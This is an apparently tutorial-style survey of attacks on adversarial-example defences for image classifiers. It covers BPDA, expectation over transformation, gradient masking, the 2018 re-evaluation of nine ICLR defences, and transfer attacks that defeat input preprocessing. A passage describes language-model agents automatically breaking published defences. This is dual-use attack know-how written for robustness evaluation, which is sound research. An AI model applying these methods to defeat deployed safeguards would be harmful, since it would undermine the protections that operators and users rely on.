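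$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_v L(f(v),y)\big|_{v=g(\hat{x})}.$$

At each step, the attacker runs the current image $\hat{x}$ through the real defence and the classifier, backpropagates from the loss only as far as the defence's output $g(\hat{x})$, and uses that gradient to update $\hat{x}$. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD.

In a one-pixel example, the defence rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. The classifier outputs "dog" if the rounded value is above 0.53 and "cat" otherwise, and its loss for a true cat rises steadily with that value. The clean pixel is 0.52, and the attack can change it by up to 0.08, with a step size of 0.02.

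| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Label | True slope | Slope used by BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | cat | 0 | positive |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | cat | 0 | positive |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | dog | – | – |

When a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, the gradient at a clean value of 0.52 is zero. Ordinary PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so PGD started there never moves. BPDA changes the label in two steps because it treats the slope of the rounding function as 1. Although that is wrong at every point, it matches the average slope. As the pixel rises from 0.47 to 0.57, the rounded value also rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

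The attacker must keep the real defence in the forward pass. Without the rounding, the classifier labels an input of 0.54 "dog", but the defended system rounds it to 0.5 and labels it "cat". An attacker who left out the rounding and stopped at 0.54 would in effect be carrying out a transfer attack from the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are approximate.

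The same method works for components that are nothing like the identity, provided the attacker can find a smooth approximation. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original paper's white-box attack, which was designed for these discrete inputs. In the same paper, perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%, which suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump between 0 and 1 with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 30%.

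### Stochastic gradients

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), by Cihang Xie and colleagues, puts two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 pixels, placing the image at a random position. Size and position can combine in 12,528 ways. An attacker can compute a correct gradient for any one combination, but the defence draws a new combination when it classifies the submitted image.

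Iterative attacks overfit to a padding position much as they overfit to a surrogate model, so even slight randomness in the padding disrupts them. In a test with only four padding positions, one pixel apart, perturbations from iterative attacks transferred poorly between positions, while those from one-step attacks transferred well.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that Xie's team came second in a 2017 contest with this defence placed in front of an adversarially trained network. Contestants' attacks could not query the defences, so the result is weak evidence of white-box robustness. In their own white-box tests, Xie and colleagues optimised a perturbation against a small, fixed set of patterns, which reduced an Inception v3 network's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over a much larger set as "computationally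 impossible".

An attacker does not have to enumerate the patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims to raise the average loss over the defence's random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample will do:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

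At every PGD step, the attacker draws $n$ fresh transformations $t_i$, backpropagates through each, averages the gradients and moves in the direction of the average. Suppose the loss gradient at a pixel is 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 under four padding positions. Half the single draws would decrease the pixel's value, but the average is 0.15, so increasing it raises the expected loss. Because the draws change at every step, the perturbation cannot overfit to a few fixed transformations.

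Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy of the resizing and padding defence to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Their targeted attack succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. DI-FGSM uses almost the same resizing and padding, but draws at most one transformation per step.

Averaging gradients also works against defences that put randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of a network's internal units at random, and its original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. For image quilting and total variance minimisation, which are both random and non-differentiable, they used BPDA within EOT.

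### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences transform the image by repeating a computation many times, using each round's output as the next round's input. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to search for the most probable image near the one it receives. Differentiating through such a loop multiplies the derivatives of all its rounds. If each of 200 rounds halves a gradient that starts at 1, the result is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which single-precision arithmetic stores as exactly zero, while doubling it each round causes overflow.

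The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It ruled out an end-to-end attack because gradients vanish through the defence's purification loop and because the attack would need too much computation. BPDA avoids differentiating through the loop, just as it does with rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend on the forward pass, skipped it on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

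They also describe reparameterisation, which avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then changes $z$ instead of the pixels and computes gradients through $f(h(z))$, which doesn't contain the loop.

Defense-GAN seems well suited to this attack because it replaces each image with the closest one that its generator $G$ can produce, so the attacker can set $h = G$ and search among the generator's outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples there that a perfect projection would have returned unchanged. But Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, by gradient descent, and the errors disrupted the perturbations. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy comes more from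 the inexact projection than from the principle behind the defence, and a better attack might well remove it. A later section covers diffusion-based purifiers, which also run long loops.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

These attacks come from a study of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence within the budget set in its original paper, so the rows are not directly comparable.

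| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
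| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, withstood attack about as well as claimed, although the claim for cascade adversarial training was only 16% accuracy.

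The 0% result for input transformations overturned an earlier ranking by Guo and colleagues, who had reported that networks with three of their transformations kept between 33% and 44% accuracy against I-FGSM, compared with 5% for an adversarially trained network. But their attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network and knew nothing about the transformations. They were therefore comparing a white-box attack on adversarial training with a transfer attack on the transformations, by the definitions used here. They acknowledged that the difference in the attacker's knowledge favoured their defences.

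Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The thermometer-encoded network was trained on weak perturbations from the special attack for discrete inputs, and such training does little to make a network resist strong ones. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not change its robustness.

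### Masking that a network learns

Gradient masking can arise without anyone designing it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examines an Inception v3 network that other researchers had trained on perturbations from a one-step attack, which resembles FGSM but steps towards the least probable class. The network resisted this attack well, and since iterative attacks seldom transferred between networks, the researchers who trained it had concluded that it should also withstand transfer attacks.

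It did not. Tramèr and colleagues measured the error rates in the table on 10,000 random ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256. The defended and undefended networks both misclassify 22.0% of clean images, so the last column subtracts that figure from each error rate before computing the share of success retained. (The clean error comes from the full test set, which makes the shares slightly approximate.)

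| Attack | Error, undefended (%) | Error, defended (%) | Success retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 69.6 | 26.6 | 10 |
| Transferred from Inception v4, one step | 43.8 | 36.3 | 66 |
| White-box, two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 | 56 |
| White-box, random half-step and then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 | 74 |

When tested with one-step attacks, this defence weakens white-box attacks far more than transfer attacks, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The last row shows that the reversal came from a poor white-box attack. Moving the image by half the budget in a random direction before computing the gradient raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack even beat the one that computed two gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were less useful to an attacker than random directions.

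Their explanation starts from the training objective. Adversarial training should minimise the loss at the worst perturbation within the budget, but here it minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\, x^{adv}_{\theta},\, y)\right],$$

where $x^{adv}_{\theta}$ is the output of a one-step attack on the network with weights $\theta$. The weights affect both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore succeed in two ways. It can make the network robust, or it can bend the loss surface around each training image until a single gradient step leads somewhere harmless. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

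Suppose again that an attack changes one pixel. Moving it by $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta - 300\delta^3$, and the budget is 0.10. The slope at the clean image is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel by 0.10, which lowers the loss by 0.20. The worst perturbation is −0.10, which raises the loss by 0.20. An undefended surrogate might have a loss that falls as the pixel rises. FGSM on that surrogate would give −0.10, and the transferred perturbation would raise the defended model's loss, which the white-box attack failed to do. Starting FGSM with a random half-step also helps. The half-step moves the pixel by −0.05 or 0.05, and the slope is −1.25 at both points. FGSM then lowers the pixel by 0.05, either to −0.10, the worst point, or back to the start.

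Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on the real network are consistent with this explanation. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the defended one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The defended network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in the wrong direction, so a flat loss surface cannot be the reason. Perturbations computed on the defended network also transferred less well, causing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary network.

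Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients don't depend on the weights being trained. In one version with a larger set of fixed networks, the loss ratio recovered to 18% and the worst error rate under transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But the error rate under the white-box one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the network trained on fewer white-box one-step perturbations. An evaluator who ran only the white-box one-step test would have preferred the masked network. Neither version was robust to white-box iterative attacks.

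### Rough loss surfaces

Some defences make the whole loss surface jagged, an effect related to the bend in the one-pixel example. k-Winners-Take-All does this deliberately to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch on a different set of units.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, average the gradient over random points around the current image:

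$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(x+\eta_i),y), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

EOT averages over a defence's random choices at a single image, so it gives no information about the slope a short distance away and doesn't help against a jagged surface without randomness. Smoothing works in both cases. In the one-pixel example, the average slope is $1 - 900\sigma^2$, which is −1.25 when $\sigma = 0.05$ and has the right sign.

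On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All under 100-step PGD from 48.2% to 30.7%. It lowered the accuracy of WCA, which adds learned noise to the network, from 58.6% to 37.6%. For SE-SNN, another noise-based defence, smoothing lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but plain PGD had already reduced it to 13.9%.

The 30.7% is probably still too high. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had already attacked k-Winners-Take-All by estimating the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell from the originally claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The networks in the two studies may differ, but the gap between 30.7% and these results suggests that averaging over a modest number of samples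 leaves much of the roughness in place.

### Signs of masking

The clearest sign of gradient masking is a transfer attack that succeeds more often than the white-box attack. This happened with thermometer encoding and the one-step-trained Inception v3. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, starting with the same network without its defence. They also suggest using a strongly adversarially trained network, or several surrogates at once.

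It is equally suspicious when a query attack beats the gradient-based ones. Query attacks estimate slopes by comparing the target's outputs at inputs farther apart than those a derivative considers, so small, step-like jumps in the outputs hardly affect them. But defences can mislead query attacks too. Carlini and colleagues observed that randomised defences were the most common obstacle to them. Other defences alter the output scores without changing the predicted label, although *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass even state-of-the-art versions.

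Other signs come from comparing an attack with weaker versions of itself. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, and more steps should not reduce its success. Success should also grow with the perturbation budget, yet Guo and colleagues found that accuracy behind image quilting hardly fell as the perturbations became stronger. With no limit on the perturbation, success must reach 100%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) noticed that the evaluation of one defence for handwritten digits had failed to reach 0% accuracy at that budget. Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses, yet a few thousand random perturbations per image brought the same defence's accuracy below 50% at a budget of 0.3.

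If a defence uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the randomness did not cause the failure, and the attack itself is probably faulty. They also suggest attacking the classifier with the defence's main components removed, because failure there would also suggest a faulty attack.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. Two attacks can also give similar results because they are equally poor.

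### When the transfer test is too weak

k-Winners-Take-All reports a transfer test that used perturbations computed on an independently trained copy of the network. The paper calls this the strongest black-box attack, but the test did not reveal the defence's weakness. Later attacks reduced the defended network's accuracy to almost 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) consider this result typical. Networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights can learn very different internal representations, so a perturbation often has to be much larger to transfer than to succeed as a white-box attack. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot normally disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. To contradict the 50.0% claimed for the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All, for example, a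 transfer attack would have had to fool the classifier on more than half the images.

A transfer attack that succeeds more often than the white-box attack is strong evidence of gradient masking, but one that succeeds less often is only weak evidence against it. Comparing the two attacks image by image is more sensitive, because it can reveal errors that the white-box attack missed even when that attack has the higher overall success rate.

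Transfer attacks are much more powerful when the attacker can build a surrogate that is almost identical to the target but easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that BPDA can be seen as such an attack, with a smoothed copy of the defended system as the surrogate. Building the copy requires the target's weights, so only a white-box attacker can use this kind of transfer.

### A recent case

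A 2024 defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", shows how much such a surrogate can reveal. The defence stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to a network. A separate classifier makes a prediction from each of several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the top score across layers and takes the third-highest remaining value, so that a few manipulated layers cannot decide the result.

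The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence was published with unusually good evidence of robustness. Its paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and included tests with AutoAttack. An unlimited attack towards the class "cat" also produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the version with publicly released code and examined its robustness more closely in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

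A plot of the loss in a two-dimensional slice around an image was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices removed most of them but left a pronounced local minimum. Averaging over the randomness instead made the surface smoother on a large scale, though it was still slightly spiky close up.

Their other diagnostic was a unit test for the attack itself. They retrained the network's final layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation code on the retrained network. A sound attack should have found an adversarial example for every image, but this one found them for 60%.

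The decisive step was to attack a copy of the defence that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then test the resulting images on the unmodified defence. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on 100 test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each of the three rows after plain PGD builds on the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
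| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more samples, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an Auto-PGD version | 10.9 | 13.6 |

On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack beat the same algorithm run directly on the target by 21 percentage points. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, perturbations computed without it should have failed once it was restored. One likely reason CrossMax masks gradients is that it selects a single ranked score per class, so the gradient passes through only a few layers at a time and jumps whenever the ranking changes.

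The case also shows that attacks need checking. In the first version of the evaluation, the defence's lead author found a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and measure them with a separate script.

### Automating adaptive attacks

That evaluation used no new techniques. Zhang and colleagues describe breaking defences as mostly a matter of applying known methods carefully enough, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation. Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied.

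In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack defences. They collected 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, and built an agent that could read files and run code. The agent first had to run the defence on an image, then make the computation differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to an iterative attack. They counted a defence as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy.

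Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, got 31 of the 51 published defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 of these and an iterative attack on 11. Gradient masking caused many of the failures between these stages. In one case the agent bypassed a non-differentiable step, as BPDA does, but the gradient it substituted only summed the pixels and gave no useful direction for an attack. The agent never found the right fix when gradients existed but pointed the wrong way.

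Later models did better in a newer version of *AutoAdvExBench*, where Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences on its own, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Far more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what automated attacks can now do. *AutoAdvExBench* also cautions that an automated success does not prove a defence ineffective, since some of the implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings.

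## Transferred perturbations against input preprocessing

BPDA and EOT give a white-box attacker usable gradients through most preprocessing steps. An attacker who transfers a perturbation doesn't need those gradients, but the preprocessing step still alters the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. In the first tests, this alteration stopped most transfer attacks. Attackers then learned to build perturbations that survive it, and at a large budget the best of these now succeed about as often against some preprocessing defences as against undefended networks.

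### What a filter does to a perturbation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which preserves the broad patterns and cancels the fine ones.

An example image is a row of eight pixels whose ends are joined, so every pixel has two neighbours. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A linear classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1 and −3 and adds the results to get a score. The attacker wants to raise this score and may change each pixel by 4 brightness steps.

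| Perturbation | Pixel changes | After the blur | Gain, no defence | Gain, blur | Gain, one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | +4 −4 +4 −4 +4 −4 +4 −4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 64 | 0 | −64 |
| Smooth | +4 +4 +4 +4 −4 −4 −4 −4 | +2 +4 +4 +2 −2 −4 −4 −2 | 32 | 24 | 16 |

FGSM on the bare classifier follows the signs of the weights and produces the alternating perturbation. Without a defence, this perturbation is twice as effective as the smooth one, but the blur removes its effect. A white-box attacker who differentiates through the blur finds the effective weights 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 and −0.5, whose signs give the smooth perturbation. The best white-box attack therefore keeps 24 of its original 64 points, while the perturbation transferred from the bare classifier keeps none.

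The last column shows what happens if the perturbation moves one pixel to the right while the weights stay in place. Random resizing and cropping have a similar effect. In a real network, the picture moves too. The network's response to large shapes mostly moves with it, but its response to individual pixels depends partly on their position. Resizing also averages neighbouring pixels, and *Guessing Smart* (2018) notes that such spatial transformations often dampen high-frequency patterns.

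JPEG compression discards mostly fine patterns. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, which removes isolated extremes. Reducing pixel values to 3 bits leaves eight levels about 36 brightness steps apart. A change of 16 steps often disappears as a result, but it grows if it pushes the pixel over a rounding threshold. A learned denoiser removes whatever resembles the perturbations in its training data.

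*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) used 5,000 images to compare the frequency content of clean images and iterative PGD perturbations. The energy of the clean images was concentrated in the low frequencies, while that of the perturbations was spread almost evenly. A filter that removes high frequencies should therefore remove much of the perturbation and little of the image.

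*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports the same even spread for an ordinarily trained network but draws the opposite conclusion, that removing high frequencies should not protect against the worst case because perturbations also occupy the low ones. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) supports this, finding many adversarial perturbations made only of low frequencies. The two conclusions are compatible because a filter can stop the perturbations that a standard attack produces and still leave the classifier vulnerable to others.

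### Early results by the attacker's knowledge

Guo and colleagues' tests of input transformations, introduced earlier, illustrate how much the result depends on the surrogate. The perturbations' Euclidean norm averaged about 6% of the image's norm. Without a transformation, the attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image.

In the simplest test, Guo and colleagues computed perturbations on that ResNet-50 and transformed the perturbed images before the same network classified them. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of images, compared with at most 76% for clean images. Total variance minimisation and image quilting gave 30% to 40%. Cropping probably did better partly because the network had been trained with random crops but none of the other transformations.

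They then trained new networks on transformed images. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with image quilting applied to its inputs, which classifies about 70% of clean images correctly. The last column gives the estimated share of those correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Images spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
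| An ordinary ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 65.6 | 6 |
| The retrained network, without the quilting step | I-FGSM | 33.2 | 52 |
| The retrained network and the quilting step | BPDA with EOT | 0 | 100 |

The first two rows are transfer attacks, which Guo and colleagues called black-box and grey-box. The last row comes from Athalye and colleagues' later attack. Quilting alone protected about half the images from an attacker who knew the classifier's weights. Most of the remaining protection in the first row came from the attacker using the wrong network.

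"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" reports its best result for a combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting in front of Inception v4. This combination was 75.1% accurate on clean images and between 70.4% and 71.5% accurate under four attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50. The paper gives no result for an undefended Inception v4 on the same images, so we can't tell how much the transformations contributed.

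### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a larger test for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Contestants submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences as programs. Each attack received images and a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, and had to return perturbed images without access to the defences. The organisers then ran the defences on the attacks' output for 5,000 secret images.

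The organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. After the contest, they also computed each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack. The table gives selected results from *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned denoiser (HGD) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4 | 25.2 |
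| 4 | Median filter | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 24 | Entry with the best worst case | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Ensemble adversarial training alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The winning defence, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), uses a network to predict the perturbation and subtracts the prediction from the image. Its designers trained it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures that they had perturbed with FGSM and I-FGSM, using many different networks. They did not ask the denoiser to restore the clean pixels exactly. Instead, it minimised

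$$\left\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \right\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised one and $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. The denoiser therefore learned to remove the changes that matter most to the classifier.

The random resizing and median filter defenses both fed their processed images to adversarially trained networks, so their scores do not measure preprocessing alone. Random resizing and padding raised the average by about 15 points over the baseline in the last row. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered the median filter, found that it made little difference to ordinary networks but protected adversarially trained ones.

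The average also overstates how robust the defences were, because it includes weak attacks and targeted ones that rarely transferred. HGD had the best average but misclassified 88% of images under its worst attack. Preprocessing stopped most of the transfer attacks available in 2017, but the competition did not show that it would stop the best ones.

The winning untargeted attack used momentum to attack eight networks at once, four of them adversarially trained, and fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average. The runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, averaged gradients over random geometric distortions of the image. Its average success rate was almost the same, at 77.7%, but its lowest rate against any single defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner. The two attacks also used different surrogates, so the distortions may not explain the whole gap. Later attacks developed the use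 of distortions with great success.

### Smoother perturbations

If a filter removes mainly high frequencies, an attacker can use low ones instead. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this against the preprocessors of the competition's four best defences. They placed each preprocessor in front of the same adversarially trained network and computed perturbations on that network without the preprocessor. They used MI-FGSM, but at each step they split the perturbation into 299 by 299 frequency components and kept only the lowest 128 by 128, about 18% of the total.

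The restricted attack beat ordinary MI-FGSM by a wide margin. Against HGD, the competition's best preprocessor, it succeeded as often as it did against the same network without HGD. Low-frequency perturbations computed on other networks also transferred better to the defended systems.

Sharma and colleagues found that restricting the perturbation to low frequencies worked better than restricting it to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The benefit therefore did not come only from giving the attack fewer directions to search. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, gave results similar to the low-frequency restriction.

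The restriction did not help when both the surrogate and the target were undefended, or on CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32-pixel images contain a much narrower range of frequencies. White-box success against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies. On ImageNet, the successful low-frequency perturbations were visible at a budget of 16/255, but they did not change what a person would recognise in the picture.

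Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, arrived at smoothing by a different route. They observed that defended networks base their decisions on different parts of the picture from ordinary networks, and suspected that perturbations fail to transfer because they are tied too closely to the parts that matter to the surrogate. Their attack therefore looks for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image:

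$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L(T_{ij}(x^{adv}),y),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shift. With shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, a direct calculation would need 441 gradients per step.

They avoid this cost with an approximation. The gradient of each term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same shift. If the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as at the original, the sum consists of shifted copies of a single gradient. Adding those copies together is the same as blurring the gradient with a kernel $W$ made up of the weights:

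$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(W * \nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

The one-step attack blurs the gradient with a kernel, and iterative attacks do the same at each step. The kernel can follow a Gaussian curve, which gives larger shifts less weight.

The justification for the approximation is weak. Dong and colleagues rely on the idea that a convolutional network recognises an object wherever it appears. If that were exactly true, the gradient would shift with the image, and shifting it back would return the original gradient without any blurring.

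The translation-invariant attack makes more sense as a way to anticipate a filter. By the chain rule, a white-box attacker who differentiates through a blur multiplies the classifier's gradient by the slopes of the blur, which blurs the gradient too. The translation-invariant attack also blurs the surrogate's gradient, but computes it at the unblurred image. In the eight-pixel example, blurring the weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1 and −3 produces the smooth perturbation, which gains 24 points behind the filter even if the attacker doesn't know the filter exists.

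The strongest version combined blurring with momentum and input diversity, and attacked four undefended networks at once. On average, it fooled eight defences, including HGD and three networks with ensemble adversarial training, on 82% of images. Attacks computed only on undefended networks could therefore defeat defences that had seemed resistant to transfer.

In a more recent benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of the blur by adding it to MI-FGSM. They use one ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent. MobileNet-v2 is a small convolutional network, PiT and Swin are vision transformers, and NRP is a learned purifier.

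| Target | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with blurred gradients |
|---|---|---|
| HGD | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 32.3 |
| VGG-16, undefended | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2, undefended | 53.4 | 46.9 |
| PiT, undefended | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| Swin, undefended | 28.1 | 19.0 |

Blurring more than doubled success against DiffPure and helped against HGD, but reduced success against three of the four undefended networks, probably because some fine patterns transfer between undefended networks and blurring removes them. Similarly, when there is no filter, the smooth perturbation in the eight-pixel example has a gain of 32 instead of 64. An evaluator who chooses an attack by its success on undefended networks could therefore miss one that works better against the defence.

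With a single surrogate and no input diversity, blurring reached only 25.4% against HGD, so blurring alone does not account for the 82% average in the earlier study.

### Averaging over many transformations

A blur prepares a perturbation for one kind of filter. An attacker who doesn't know which preprocessing step the target uses can prepare for several at once. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general objective:

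$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L(f_s(T(x+\delta)),y)\right],$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate and $T$ is a random transformation. This is EOT with the surrogate in place of the target. A white-box attacker averages over the defence's actual random choices, while a transfer attacker averages over transformations that the defence might resemble.

OPS takes the averaging furthest. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a variant that draws several random perturbations at each step, adds each to the current image, and applies several random operations to each result. It then averages the gradients from all these copies with the gradient at the current image. With $N_e$ perturbations and $N_p$ operations for each, the average covers $N_eN_p+1$ gradients. Averaging mostly cancels patterns that work only at exact pixel positions or brightness values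 and reinforces those that survive many kinds of distortion.

Wang and colleagues report how much averaging helps against three learned preprocessing defences. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the same surrogate and budget as above.

| Attack | Transformations at each step | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | One random resizing and padding | 42.0 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
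| DEM | Several differently resized copies | 74.8 | 59.3 | 35.6 |
| L2T | Learned combinations | 85.5 | 80.2 | 42.1 |
| OPS | Many random operations and perturbations | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

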